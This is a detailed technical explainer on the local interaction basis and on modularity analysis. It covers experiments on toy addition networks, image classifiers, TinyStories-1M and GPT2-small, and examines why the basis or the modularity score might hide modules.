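The code also contains older formulas for the basis and the edges. According to *rib (LIB)*, one can produce stray edges, and another is known to give bad results in some cases. The documentation describes the combination that matches the published method as the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version".

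## What did the graphs of toy networks and language models show?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the local interaction basis on a small transformer that adds numbers, a small image classifier, TinyStories-1M and GPT2-small. They trained five copies each of the addition network and the classifier, starting from different random weights, and used pretrained versions of the two language models. The addition network was the best test of the search for modules, because researchers had already worked out how such networks compute their answers.

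### Addition on a clock face

The addition network takes two numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder of x + y after division by 113. It is a transformer with one block, a residual stream of 128 numbers per token and no layer norm. The team trained five of these networks, each on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and tested each on the rest. All five reached 100% accuracy on both sets.

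Transformers tend to learn a "clock" algorithm for this task, which treats numbers as positions on a circle with 113 marks. In a simple version, the network gives each candidate answer a the score

cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113),

where k is a whole number called the frequency. The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less, but with a single frequency some wrong answers come very close. At frequency 49, for example, an answer that is 30 too high scores 0.998. The same answer scores 0.85 at frequency 38 and −0.94 at frequency 36, so adding up the scores for all three frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

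The network can process each frequency separately until it adds up the scores, so a good method should find roughly one module per frequency. In the graph that Bushnaq and colleagues chose to present, the Leiden algorithm largely put the network's most important frequencies, 49, 38 and 36, in separate groups.

Two choices helped to produce this result. The team picked the network with the simplest graph out of the five, and they tuned the Leiden algorithm's resolution, γ. This setting multiplies the chance term in Q, so lowering it favours fewer and larger groups. If a graph consists of two equal groups, merging them raises the score when more than γ/2 of the edge weight runs between them. That threshold is half of the weight at the default resolution of 1, and a quarter at 0.5, the value the team used.

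The other four networks had less clear-cut modules, and the team concluded that the search worked "sometimes but not reliably". This weakens any negative result for GPT2-small, because a method that often fails to separate a few known frequencies in a one-block network could easily miss modules in a twelve-block model. Researchers also don't know what modules GPT2-small should have, so they can't tune the resolution to find them.

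### LIB against PCA on the addition networks

The team also used edge ablation to find how many edges each addition network needed to keep 99.9% accuracy. For the first network, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, out of 16,384 possible edges between two layers with 128 directions each. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across attention in all five networks, but across the MLP it needed fewer in three and more in the other two.

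LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that the network does not use. Bushnaq and colleagues checked the first 25 directions between attention and the MLP in each network for any with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They counted 14 in the PCA basis and 3 in LIB across the five networks, though they expected this rough test to produce some false positives.

The directions themselves were no purer in LIB than in PCA. Among the top ten directions in each layer, the team counted those with more than 90% of their variance from a single frequency. Together, the first four networks had 61 such directions in LIB and 63 in PCA. The fifth had 13 in LIB and 5 in PCA, which made LIB look better on average, but the researchers treated this network as an outlier.

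They also tried the global interaction basis. On the first addition network, it needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, about the same as the local version, and its directions were very similar. The two versions had little room to differ in such a shallow network, because the next layer is never far from the output. The team gives no edge counts for TinyStories-1M, whose eight blocks leave more room for a difference.

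### Animals and vehicles

The image classifiers had two hidden layers of 60 neurons each and learned to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They got 46.6 to 48.4% of the test images right, a little better than the 41% of a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels and far below the 87% of an early convolutional network. The researchers expected the classifiers to rely on crude cues such as hue and brightness.

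LIB succeeded most clearly on these networks, needing fewer edges than PCA between every pair of adjacent layers in all five. In the network the team examined most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although the two hidden layers could have 3,600 edges between them.

In this network's graph, a path of thick edges ran from the pixels to the output through one direction in each layer. These directions distinguished animals from vehicles. The direction in the final layer ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly about 93% of the time, compared with about 95% for the network's full output. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

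The distinction between animals and vehicles explained only 54% of the variance along this path's direction. The rest could have been noise or a second function. To find out, the team replaced the direction's value for each image with the average for the image's true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, whereas overwriting a useful second function should have done some harm.

Some improvement was expected, since the correction gives the network part of the answer. Before the correction, the network put more probability on the right category, animal or vehicle, for 88.2% of images, so its accuracy on those images was about 47.6/88.2, or 54%. If the correction fixed the category every time, and the network then did as well on the remaining images, its overall accuracy would also be about 54%. The measured accuracy is close to this, which suggests that the direction carried nearly all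 of the network's information about the category.

The team noticed this path by looking at the graph, and they do not report dividing the classifiers into groups. A chain of single directions shows that LIB can isolate a meaningful variable, but not that the network has modules, so the evidence that the search for modules can succeed comes from the addition networks.

### Position in GPT2-small

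In GPT2-small, the first four LIB directions track a token's position in the text. Position explained about 97% of the variance in these directions at the start of the sixth block, and the pattern was similar in most other layers. The first direction separates the first token from all the others. Values along the second grow steadily through the text, and values along the third and fourth rise and fall repeatedly.

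Other research supports this description. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token at the input to mark its position. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions account for about 90% of the variance in these vectors. In those dimensions, the vectors form a helix, which combines a steady climb with a rotation, much as the second, third and fourth LIB directions do.

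The pattern persists deeper in the model. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged activations at each position over 6,400 texts and found that the averages often trace a smooth spiral. In GPT-2, this positional component occupied only about 11 dimensions, but averaged over the layers, its size by their measure was 0.84 times that of the full centred activations.

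The first token is a special case because later tokens direct so much attention to it. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured this in the same small model on inputs of 40 tokens. Over eight of the twelve layers, tokens in the second half of the input directed 56% of their attention to the first position. That share fell below 2% when they replaced the first position's vector with the second's, but hardly changed when they erased the first token's identity, so the model was responding to the position rather than the word there.

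The position directions are therefore real variables that GPT2-small uses. But Bushnaq and colleagues saw very similar directions in the PCA basis, so finding them does not require LIB.

### The other directions

To interpret the remaining directions, the team looked at text that gave each one its highest values, its lowest values and values in four ranges between them. Direction 105 in the sixth block, one of the clearer cases, often had its highest values on the first token of a surname or brand name, such as "Nugent" or "Tupperware", but some of the other examples did not fit this pattern.

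Direction 109 had most of its highest values on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, and others on surnames beginning with H. Its lowest values were mostly on "cos" and similar tokens. These patterns didn't explain the texts with intermediate values, so the extreme examples probably gave a false impression of what the direction tracks.

The team chose three more directions at random from the same block, and two had no clear meaning. The third had its most negative values on words about watching, but again this did not explain its other values. Most PCA directions were about as hard to interpret, so the second stage of the method had not produced the more meaningful directions the team had hoped for.

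The interactions were not much easier to understand. The team drew the graph of the sixth block with only the first 50 directions in each layer, so each step has at most 2,500 edges. Across the layer norms, most directions connected only to their own continuations and to the extra node for the variance. The first-token direction had the strongest effect on that node. This fits what Baroni and colleagues measured in the larger GPT-2 Medium, where the first token's activation is typically almost ten times as long as other tokens' activations.

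Across attention, the first-token direction and the direction that grows steadily with position had strong edges to most of the outputs. This is plausible, since what a token attends to often depends on its position. The other edges across attention and the MLP looked relatively dense, and the researchers could make little sense of them.

### How many interactions do the language models need?

The team measured sparseness in the language models by cutting edges until the loss rose by 0.1. In GPT2-small they could remove 80 to 95% of the edges in an attention or MLP step, with only slight differences between LIB and PCA. LIB needed somewhat fewer edges in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy.

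The graph is denser than these percentages suggest. If two layers have 768 directions each, the remaining 5 to 20% is about 29,000 to 118,000 edges, or an average of 38 to 154 into each direction in the second layer. The addition network whose counts the team published and the closely examined classifier needed less than 1% of the possible edges between the layers described above, even under stricter limits on lost performance.

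A loss increase of 0.1 is a large allowance. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token, so this increase typically lowers that probability by about 10%. Baroni and colleagues measured a loss of 3.10 for GPT2-small and 2.81 for GPT-2 Medium on the same web text, so the allowance is about a third of the gap between the two models. Heimersheim (2024) roughly estimates in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that even a loss difference of 0.05 is like shrinking GPT2-small from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

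Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that the limit was arbitrary and that an increase of this size matters. They used the limit only to compare the two bases. They also cut edges in one step at a time, so the test does not show that the model would still work if it lost 80% of the edges in every step at once.

On the other hand, the counts are upper limits, so GPT2-small may need fewer interactions than the test found, in either basis.

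LIB did better on TinyStories-1M, where it was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. The method may suit this smaller model better, since its residual stream has only 64 numbers per token, or the larger dataset used to build its basis may have helped. The team did not repeat the GPT2-small experiment with more data, because even removing 90% of edges instead of 80% would not have been enough for their purposes.

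These counts don't show whether the models have modules, because a sparse graph need not be modular. A graph made of ten equal, unconnected groups, with every possible edge inside each group, would have 10% of all possible edges. That is within the range for GPT2-small, but a random graph could have just as many edges.

### The evidence for "no modules"

The paper's only evidence on modules in the language models is one sentence in the conclusion, which says that the team did "not find evidence of modularity" in the LIB graphs. The introduction to the language model experiments says that they test both sparseness and modularity, but the part it refers to reports only the results of cutting edges. In a summary on Apollo Research's website, Bushnaq and colleagues write that they "can identify no modules or interpretable features" in language models, also giving no figures.

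The paper does not report Q for either language model, the number or sizes of the groups the Leiden algorithm found, or the resolution the team used. The documentation for the code, *rib (LIB)*, lists scripts for training the toy networks, building graphs and cutting directions or edges, but none for finding modules.

The sentence in the conclusion could therefore mean that the algorithm returned groups with a low score, that it returned groups with a respectable score that made no sense to the researchers, or that the researchers judged the graphs too dense for a detailed search to be worthwhile. A remark in the paper suggests the last of these. The researchers write that even with a larger dataset, LIB would very likely not make a "fine-grained modularity analysis" of GPT2-small possible. They attributed the failure on language models to superposition.

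Even random graphs can have a high Q, so a score alone would not have settled the question. Filan and colleagues had compared image networks with shuffled graphs, but Bushnaq and colleagues published no such comparison for the language models.

They also published no graph of an untrained GPT2-small. The residual stream, attention and layer norm connect directions in certain ways regardless of what the model has learned, so an untrained copy would help show how much of the density comes from the architecture rather than from training.

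## Could the construction of the basis hide modules?

Bushnaq and colleagues attributed the negative result to superposition, but LIB can also fail on a network whose features do fit in a basis. LIB chooses its directions using averages over a dataset, and these averages do not always identify the directions that separate the modules.

### Two modules of equal strength

Consider a step with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its outputs are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), so it has two modules with one channel each. The inputs are already white, and the Jacobian depends on their signs:

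| Input (x₁, x₂) | Jacobian |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | diag(1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | diag(1, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | diag(0, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | diag(0, 0) |

Each derivative is 1 on half of the inputs, so the averaged matrix is

M = mean of JᵀJ = diag(½, ½).

Every direction is an eigenvector of this matrix, with eigenvalue ½. A nudge of a given size has the same average squared effect in every direction, so the procedure does not favor the original axes over any rotation of them. PCA on the outputs has the same problem, because the outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

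Suppose the procedure happens to return the axes rotated by 45 degrees, u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and combines the outputs in the same way. At the input (1, −1), the Jacobian changes from diag(1, 0) to a matrix whose entries are all ½, so each output depends on both inputs. Under LIB's formula for edge weights, the original graph has two edges of weight 0.71 and a Q of 0.5. The rotated graph has one edge of weight 0.71 and two of weight 0.5, and its best Q is 0.20. A fourth edge would appear if the inputs varied continuously.

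The individual Jacobians are enough to find the right axes, because all four are diagonal in the original axes and diag(1, 0) is diagonal only in those. Averaging the products JᵀJ loses this information.

Doubling the strength of the first module changes the outputs to 2ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and the averaged matrix becomes diag(2, ½). Its only eigenvectors lie along the original axes, so the modules reappear, although they were just as separate before. LIB distinguishes modules by how strongly they affect the next layer, so it can miss a clean separation between modules of equal strength.

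### Near-ties and sampling noise

Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but near-ties cause the same problem when the averages come from a limited sample. Suppose 200 inputs to the original example include 51 each of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 49 each of the other two, instead of 50 of each. The inputs now have a correlation of 0.02. After whitening, M has an eigenvalue of 0.51 along v and 0.49 along u, so the procedure returns the axes turned by exactly 45 degrees. If the first module is twice as strong, the same sample turns the axes by less than two degrees.

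In general, if two directions have eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, an error e in the off-diagonal entry of M turns the axes by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2e/(λ₁ − λ₂).

An error of 0.01 turns them by 0.4 degrees if the eigenvalues differ by 1.5, and by 22.5 degrees if they differ by 0.02.

*Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (Constantine and Gleich, 2014) proves a more general bound for functions with a single output, using the same kind of averaged matrix. The bound on the error in the leading directions is inversely proportional to the gap between the last of their eigenvalues and the next one. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the data needed to guarantee the same accuracy.

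A group of directions can therefore be reliable as a whole even if the individual directions are not. If ten eigenvalues are nearly equal but far from all the others, the data determine the ten-dimensional space well but barely constrain the choice of axes within it. LIB still draws ten separate nodes, and these may mix several modules.

Constantine and Gleich recommend checking for instability by resampling the data with replacement, recomputing the directions and measuring how far they move. For the language models, Bushnaq and colleagues do not report this check or the eigenvalues, which would show how many were nearly equal.

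### Modules with correlated variables

More data does not help if the modules' variables are correlated. Whitening makes LIB's coordinates uncorrelated on the dataset, so two correlated variables cannot both be coordinates.

If x₁ and x₂ in the original example are equal on three quarters of the inputs, their correlation is ½, and the eigenvalues are 0.75 along v and 0.25 along u. These are not nearly tied, so the basis is unique, but it is the one turned by 45 degrees. Doubling the strength of the first module no longer solves the problem, because although one new coordinate is close to x₁, the other still contains about 0.6 units of x₁ for every unit of x₂, with the opposite sign.

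This could matter a lot for language models because many variables in text are correlated. For example, text with many semicolons also tends to have many curly brackets, but a model could still process the two separately.

### False modules in linear networks

LIB can also make a network look more modular than it is. In a purely linear network, each principal component of the output is a fixed weighted sum of the activations in any earlier layer. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that LIB's coordinates are exactly these sums, so each coordinate has the same value in every layer, and the graph consists of parallel chains with no links between them.

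The proof works for any weights, so a linear network made of ten random 768-by-768 matrices would appear to have 768 separate modules. If the chains had equal weights, Q would be about 0.999. The chains would depend on the dataset as well as the network, because a dataset with different correlations would generally produce different chains.

The layer norm steps in GPT2-small come closest to this case, so their one-to-one connections are not evidence that the model has learned modules.

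The same property makes the density of the attention and MLP steps more informative. Apart from sampling error, LIB diagonalizes any step whose Jacobian is the same for all inputs, so the dense connections in these steps must come from Jacobians that differ between inputs.

The structure can be simple for a single input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a version of the Jacobian for one input sequence at a time and finds that it has very low rank in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading singular vectors correspond to words about bridges and local geography, particularly the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding one basis for all inputs, though it does not show that the models have modules.

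Averaging over inputs can still preserve meaningful directions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens, a method by Gurnee and colleagues that averages the Jacobians from a middle layer to the last layer over many texts and positions. This yields a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. LIB instead averages the products JᵀJ and forces the resulting directions to form a basis.

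### The assumptions behind the basis

The theory behind LIB assumes that activations f and gradients g are independent, so Bushnaq and colleagues averaged them separately:

mean of (fⱼfⱼ′ · gᵢgᵢ′) ≈ (mean of fⱼfⱼ′) · (mean of gᵢgᵢ′).

This approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose an activation f is 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the same is true of a gradient g. Each has an average square of 1, so the approximation gives 1 for the average of f²g². The true average is 100 if f and g are large on the same inputs, and 0 if they are never large together. A module that operates only on certain kinds of text could easily produce such a dependence.

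The theory also treats each layer separately, so it ignores trade-offs between layers. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and both weights are 1. Raising one weight slightly and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output almost unchanged, but analyzing each layer separately does not reveal this.

Martens and Grosse had tested both assumptions on small networks and used them to approximate second derivatives with little computation. If the assumptions fail, one can still compute the basis, but there is less reason to expect its directions to reflect the network's free parameters.

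Bushnaq and colleagues also had no proof that LIB gives the sparsest possible graph. In the example with correlated inputs, LIB's graph has three edges and the original has two, so LIB does not always find the sparsest one.

One alternative is to search for sparse interactions directly, as *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does with sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries that describe each activation using a few active features. Adding a training loss term that favours sparse Jacobians made the interactions much sparser than those between ordinary sparse autoencoders. This shows that how dense a model's interactions appear depends on whether the method tries to make them sparse. However, these dictionaries have more features than dimensions, so the experiment does not show that a better basis exists.

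LIB works backwards from the output, so errors in its estimate of M also carry over to earlier layers. M determines how much each direction counts when LIB builds the basis for the preceding layer. GPT2-small has six graph layers in each of its 12 blocks, so the basis at the start of the model depends on about 70 successive estimates. An arbitrary rotation among tied directions does no harm to earlier layers, because it leaves the total squared effect on those directions unchanged.

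### Was there enough data?

The team estimated M for GPT2-small using 512,000 tokens from only 500 sequences, whereas the 10 million tokens for TinyStories-1M came from 50,000 sequences. The number of sequences matters as well as the number of tokens, because tokens in the same sequence tend to share a topic and style. A feature that matters in one sequence in a thousand has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500 sequences, but would appear in about 50 sequences in a sample of 50,000.

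GPT2-small also has more directions to tell apart, because its residual stream has 768 dimensions, compared with 64 in TinyStories-1M. Suppose the eigenvalues in each model span a factor of a million and are evenly spaced in ratio. Each eigenvalue would then be about 2% larger than the next in GPT2-small and about 25% larger in TinyStories-1M. If a quantity varies by about as much as its mean, its average has a typical error of 4.5% with 500 independent samples and 0.45% with 50,000. If the tokens in a sequence are strongly dependent, the error could therefore exceed the 2% gap, and many neighbouring directions in GPT2-small could be mixed. The directions in TinyStories-1M should be much more reliable.

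A shortage of data is thus a plausible reason why the team found no modules in GPT2-small, but it is a much weaker explanation for TinyStories-1M, where they also found none.

The team decided against a larger run on GPT2-small because they did not expect it to make the graph sparse enough. Computing time does not seem to have been a decisive obstacle, since 10 million tokens would have taken about 480 GPU-hours if the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens.

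Their reasoning is sensible for sparseness but does not apply to modules. A larger sample could have separated modules that the smaller one mixed, so the experiment would still have been worth running.

### Saturated softmaxes

A commenter on Apollo Research's forum post about the papers suggested another possible fault. Attention uses a function called softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. With two tokens, if the first gets a share p, the derivative of p with respect to the difference between the scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the scores are equal, but less than 0.00005 when they differ by 10. The softmax is then saturated, meaning almost no gradient passes through it. A direction that decides which token the model attends to could therefore look unimportant in the Jacobian, and LIB might shrink or drop it.

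Someone, evidently a member of the team, replied that evaluating gradients along a whole path from a baseline gave "qualitatively similar results". This is a relevant test because such a path can pass through points where the scores are closer together and the gradient is larger, but they gave no figures. They also pointed out that a saturated softmax really is insensitive to small changes. Two nodes that always communicate through a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit of information, though that bit may be very important.

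Saturation also does not easily explain a graph that is too dense, because missing gradients would tend to remove edges and make the network look more modular than it is. They could still hide modules by distorting the basis, but the similar results along a whole path make this less likely.

### What the other experiments rule out

LIB worked on the image classifiers and partly worked on the addition networks, which rules out a gross error in the method or its code.

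There is also a good theoretical reason to use gradients. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, describes ten neurons whose weighted sum approximates x². Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects the output, but PCA on the activations is unlikely to find it. LIB would keep that direction and drop the other nine, because every gradient of the output is proportional to the same set of weights. The essay lists combining PCA on activations and gradients among the methods that use information about a model's computations, but argues that the basic version of any published method probably can't handle all the cases the essay describes.

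The addition networks are an easy test for two reasons. The different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of input pairs, so whitening does not force them to mix. Ties between the sine and cosine of one frequency are also harmless, because any rotation of the two still has that frequency.

Even so, only about half of the leading LIB directions in these networks were nearly pure. Near-ties between frequencies could have caused some of the mixing, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that directions in later layers need not be pure.

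LIB's failure on TinyStories-1M is unlikely to come from using Jacobians only to the next layer, because the global interaction basis gave similar results on that model. But the global version whitens the activations in the same way and also averages products of Jacobians, so ties and correlations could cause problems for both methods.

Correlated variables are therefore the most serious unexamined problem, because neither the larger sample for TinyStories-1M nor the global basis would have fixed it. Researchers could test for it by running two copies of an addition network side by side. With independent inputs, the copies would produce exact ties between known modules, and overlapping inputs would add correlations. Bushnaq and colleagues report no such experiment.

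## Could the graph measure miss modules?

Even in a good basis, modules can go unnoticed if the graph's edges are badly weighted or the score measures the wrong thing. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that their measure was an approximation and called their search "a first proof of concept rather than the definitive method".

### Counting nodes or counting edges

The researchers wanted to measure node connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal separates two groups. Q instead measures how much edge weight runs between the groups.

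A graph could have two groups of ten nodes, with a link between every pair of nodes inside each group and ten links between the groups. If all ten of these start at a single node in the first group, removing that node separates the groups, so the node connectivity is 1. If no two of the ten share a node, the node connectivity is 10. Q is 0.4 in both cases, because 90 links run inside the groups and 10 between them.

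The theory of free parameters favours counting nodes, because each variable that two modules share imposes a single constraint, however many nodes read it.

A hub with strong links can also hide two groups that Q would otherwise reveal. Suppose the groups have no direct links, but a 21st node is linked to each of the other twenty. If every link has a weight of 1 and the hub counts as a member of one group, Q is about 0.40. If the hub's links have a weight of 10, Q falls to about 0.10, although removing the hub would still separate the groups. GPT2-small has hubs, such as the position directions with strong edges to most of the attention outputs. Removing these hubs before searching for groups would be a simple test, but the paper does not report it.

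Standard algorithms can quickly find the smallest set of nodes that separates two known groups. Searching over all possible groups is much harder, and the team had no efficient way to do it, so they used Q with the Leiden algorithm.

The algorithm is unlikely to be the main problem. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) describes how it starts with every node in its own group and moves nodes between groups to raise the score. It then refines the groups, treats each refined group as a single node and repeats. The paper proves that each group the algorithm returns is connected and that merging two of them cannot raise the score. The algorithm may still miss the highest-scoring division, but any faults in the score would affect even a perfect search.

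### Why the edges are logarithms

The team replaced each edge weight E with log(E/c) so that Q would better reflect node connectivity. The cutoff c (ε in the paper) is the weight of the lightest edge that the network needs to keep its performance, as determined by edge ablation.

The logarithm comes from *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape*, in which Bushnaq and colleagues asked how many degrees of freedom a link between two modules removes. Suppose the second module reads a variable in the first through a weight w. A change of size d in the variable disturbs the second module by about wd and adds about w²d² to the behavioural loss. If the loss may rise by at most ε, then

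d² < ε/w².

A weaker link therefore lets the variable change more. If changes in the variable typically have size 1, a link with w = √ε effectively doesn't constrain it, because a change of that size stays within the limit. A link with w = 1 imposes the full constraint, d² < ε.

Degrees of freedom correspond to exponents in the formula for the volume of good solutions, so the strength of a constraint depends on the logarithm of this limit. With c = √ε, a link removes

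log(w/c) / log(1/c)

times as many degrees of freedom as a link with w = 1. If c is 0.01, a link of 0.1 removes half as many and a link of 0.01 removes none. Two independent links of 0.1 therefore remove as many as one link of 1, although their weights add up to only 0.2.

The logarithm also reduces the effect of hubs. In the 21-node example, a cutoff of 0.01 and base-10 logarithms turn the weights of 1 and 10 into 2 and 3, which raises Q from 0.10 to 0.37.

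But the graph does not follow the theory exactly. The theory has one term for each variable, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the variable's weight could be the sum of its links to the other module. If ten nodes read a variable through links of 0.1, the sum is 1 and its logarithmic weight is 2. The graph instead takes the logarithm of each edge separately, giving ten edges of weight 1 and a total of 10, so it still counts a variable many times if many nodes read it.

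The theory paper also proposed searching for modules by minimizing the sum of the logarithmic weights between them instead of maximizing Q. It treated the logarithmic rule as a rough starting guess because the constraints from different variables are rarely independent.

### How logarithms can hide modules

Logarithms shrink the difference between strong and weak edges, which makes modules less distinct. Consider two equal groups with as many edges between them as inside them. If the inside edges have a weight of 1 and the others 0.1, then

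Q = 1/1.1 − ½ ≈ 0.41.

With a cutoff of 0.01, the logarithmic weights are 2 and 1, and

Q = 2/3 − ½ ≈ 0.17.

The result depends on the cutoff. Q would be 0.31 with a cutoff of 0.05 but only 0.10 with a cutoff of 0.001. A stricter limit on lost performance tends to lower the cutoff, so it can make the same network look less modular.

At the default resolution of 1, the best division still separates the two groups. At a resolution of 0.5, which the team used for its clearest addition network, the groups merge if more than a quarter of the edge weight lies between them. The original weights put 9% there, so the groups stay separate, but the logarithmic weights put a third there, so they merge. It is unclear whether this happened in the language models, because the resolution used for them is unknown.

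### Averaging over different kinds of text

The team averaged over the dataset using the root mean square, which can hide modules because it can give a strong edge used on few tokens the same weight as a weaker edge used on all of them.

Suppose the edges within two equal groups always have strength 1, and the edges between them have strength 10 on recipes and 0 on everything else. If recipes make up 1% of tokens, every edge has a weight of 1 and Q is 0 for this division, even though the groups are separate on the other 99% of tokens. If the weights were average absolute strengths instead, the edges between the groups would have a weight of 0.1 and Q would be 0.41.

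The root mean square is a reasonable measure of how much an edge matters to the behavioural loss, because an error of 10 on 1% of tokens adds as much squared error as an error of 1 on all of them. But it doesn't measure how often two groups interact. Bushnaq and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and left other averages to future work.

Modules can also disappear if the model uses the same directions in different combinations. For example, a step might have two inputs and two outputs. On prose, the first input affects only the first output and the second affects only the second. On code, each input affects only the other output. A graph of either kind of text alone would have two separate channels and a Q of 0.5. If half of the tokens are prose and half are code, the combined graph has four equal edges, which link every input to every output. McDiarmid and Skerman note that complete bipartite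 graphs like this one have a modularity of 0.

Building a separate graph for each kind of text would reveal this structure. Each graph's Q would need to be compared with the Q expected by chance, because a narrower dataset may use fewer edges, and sparseness alone raises Q.

### Small modules in a large graph

Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007) that maximizing Q can merge two small modules, even clearly separate ones, if the whole graph is large enough.

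Their example is a ring of 30 groups, each with five nodes that are all linked to one another. A single link joins each group to the next. Treating each group as a module gives a Q of 0.876, but combining neighbouring groups into pairs gives 0.888, so a search that found the highest Q would return the pairs instead of the individual groups.

This happens because the chance term depends on the size of the whole graph. Suppose two groups have d₁ and d₂ edge ends and one link between them, in a graph with L links. Merging them adds 1/L to the share of links inside groups and d₁d₂/2L² to the share expected by chance, so it raises Q whenever

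d₁d₂ < 2L.

In the ring, each group has 22 edge ends and L is 330. The product for two neighboring groups is 22 × 22 = 484, which is less than 2L = 660, so they merge. With only ten groups, L would be 110 and the same groups would stay separate.

For weakly connected modules of equal size, the limit is about √(L/2) internal edges, where L is the total number of edges in the graph. If an attention or MLP step in GPT2-small has 29,000 to 118,000 edges after ablation, modules with fewer than about 120 to 240 internal edges could merge, assuming similar edge weights. A module in which eleven directions in one layer each connect to the same eleven in the next has only 121 edges. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that the limit can rise to a quarter of all edges when modules share many edges with the rest of the graph.

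The addition networks hardly tested this. The team published counts for one of them, which needed 215 edges across attention and the MLP, so the limit for clearly separate modules was only about ten edges.

Changing the resolution does not fully solve the problem. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues found in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that a score with an adjustable resolution can still miss modules below a certain size, and that there is no known principle for choosing the right setting. If modules vary widely in size, a single setting may not find them all. Lowering the resolution to 0.5, as the team did, raises that minimum size by about 40%.

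### Dividing the model by depth

In deep networks, Q can also be high just because neighbouring layers are grouped together, even if each layer has no internal structure. An interaction graph has edges only between neighbouring layers, but the standard chance term assigns some expected weight to every pair of nodes, including nodes in distant layers.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004), found the same effect in a simple chain. If each of S nodes is linked only to its two neighbours, cutting the chain into segments gives a Q of about 1 − 2/√S, which is 0.8 for 100 nodes.

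GPT2-small has about 72 steps between graph layers. Suppose that every step is fully connected and has the same total weight. Cutting the model into nine blocks of about eight layers leaves 64 of the 72 steps inside blocks, so

Q ≈ 64/72 − 1/9 ≈ 0.78.

Suppose the model also has four equal modules running side by side from the first layer to the last, with 80% of the edge weight inside them. Grouping the nodes by module gives a Q of 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Cutting the modules into shorter pieces raises this to about 0.71, which is still less than 0.78. The division with the highest Q would therefore separate early layers from late ones and would not reveal the four modules.

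Searching one block of the transformer at a time would largely avoid this. With six steps of equal weight, dividing by depth gives a modularity of at most about 0.32, so the four modules would score higher. The published graph of the addition network has only two steps, so success there is weak evidence that the search would work on deep graphs.

Unlike the standard formula, the one in the paper compares only nodes in neighbouring layers. Taken literally, it removes the advantage of cutting by depth, but it also makes the chance term very small in a deep graph. With 72 steps, the four modules would merge into one if about 0.5% or more of the edge weight ran between them. The paper does not explain how the software handled this, or whether the team searched whole language models or parts of them.

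### What would a random graph score?

The score of the random graph used for comparison, called a null model, depends heavily on the graph's density. Guimerà and colleagues give the example of a random graph with 200 nodes and a 2% chance of a link between any two. A random division into seven groups would put about 8 links inside each group, but the best division typically puts about 36 in each, which gives a Q of almost 0.5.

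Dense random graphs score much lower. McDiarmid and Skerman report that a random graph's modularity falls roughly as one over the square root of the average number of links per node. Their earlier result was 0.26 for twelve links per node. Scaling it to the 38 to 154 links per direction in GPT2-small gives about 0.15 to 0.07. This is only a rough guide because the model's graph has layers and unequal weights, but it suggests that a Q of 0.3 within one step could be strong evidence of modules.

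The same comparison shows that taking logarithms does less harm than the drop in Q from 0.41 to 0.17 in the earlier example suggests. If there are 768 directions on each side, shuffling the logarithmic weights would leave a Q of less than 0.03, so the modules would still be easy to distinguish from chance.

However, a Q slightly above zero is almost no evidence of modules. A fully connected step with equal weights scores exactly 0, but *On graphs with modularity zero or near-zero* (2023) proves that removing any one edge makes the score positive, provided each layer has at least two nodes.

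The number of groups can also be misleading. *When are networks truly modular?*, by Reichardt and Bornholdt, reports that dense random graphs tend to divide into a few large communities. If the Leiden algorithm had returned a few large groups for GPT2-small, that would not have shown that the model had a few large modules.

A good null model for these graphs would shuffle the edge weights within each step, as Filan and colleagues did when they used n-cut to search for groups of neurons. The shuffled copies would have the same number of layers, so they would show how much of Q came from depth. To test for modules beyond the effect of hubs, the shuffling would also have to preserve each node's total weight.

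### The Constant Potts Model

The Leiden algorithm can also maximize a score that avoids the resolution limit. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, propose the Constant Potts Model, which replaces the chance term with a fixed charge γ for each pair of nodes in the same group. Counting each pair once, the score is

Σ (Aᵢⱼ − γ),

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j. Merging two groups raises this score only if the average weight between their nodes is greater than γ. In the ring of five-node groups, one of the 25 possible links between neighbouring groups exists, so they merge only if γ is below 0.04. This is true whether the ring has 30 groups or 3,000.

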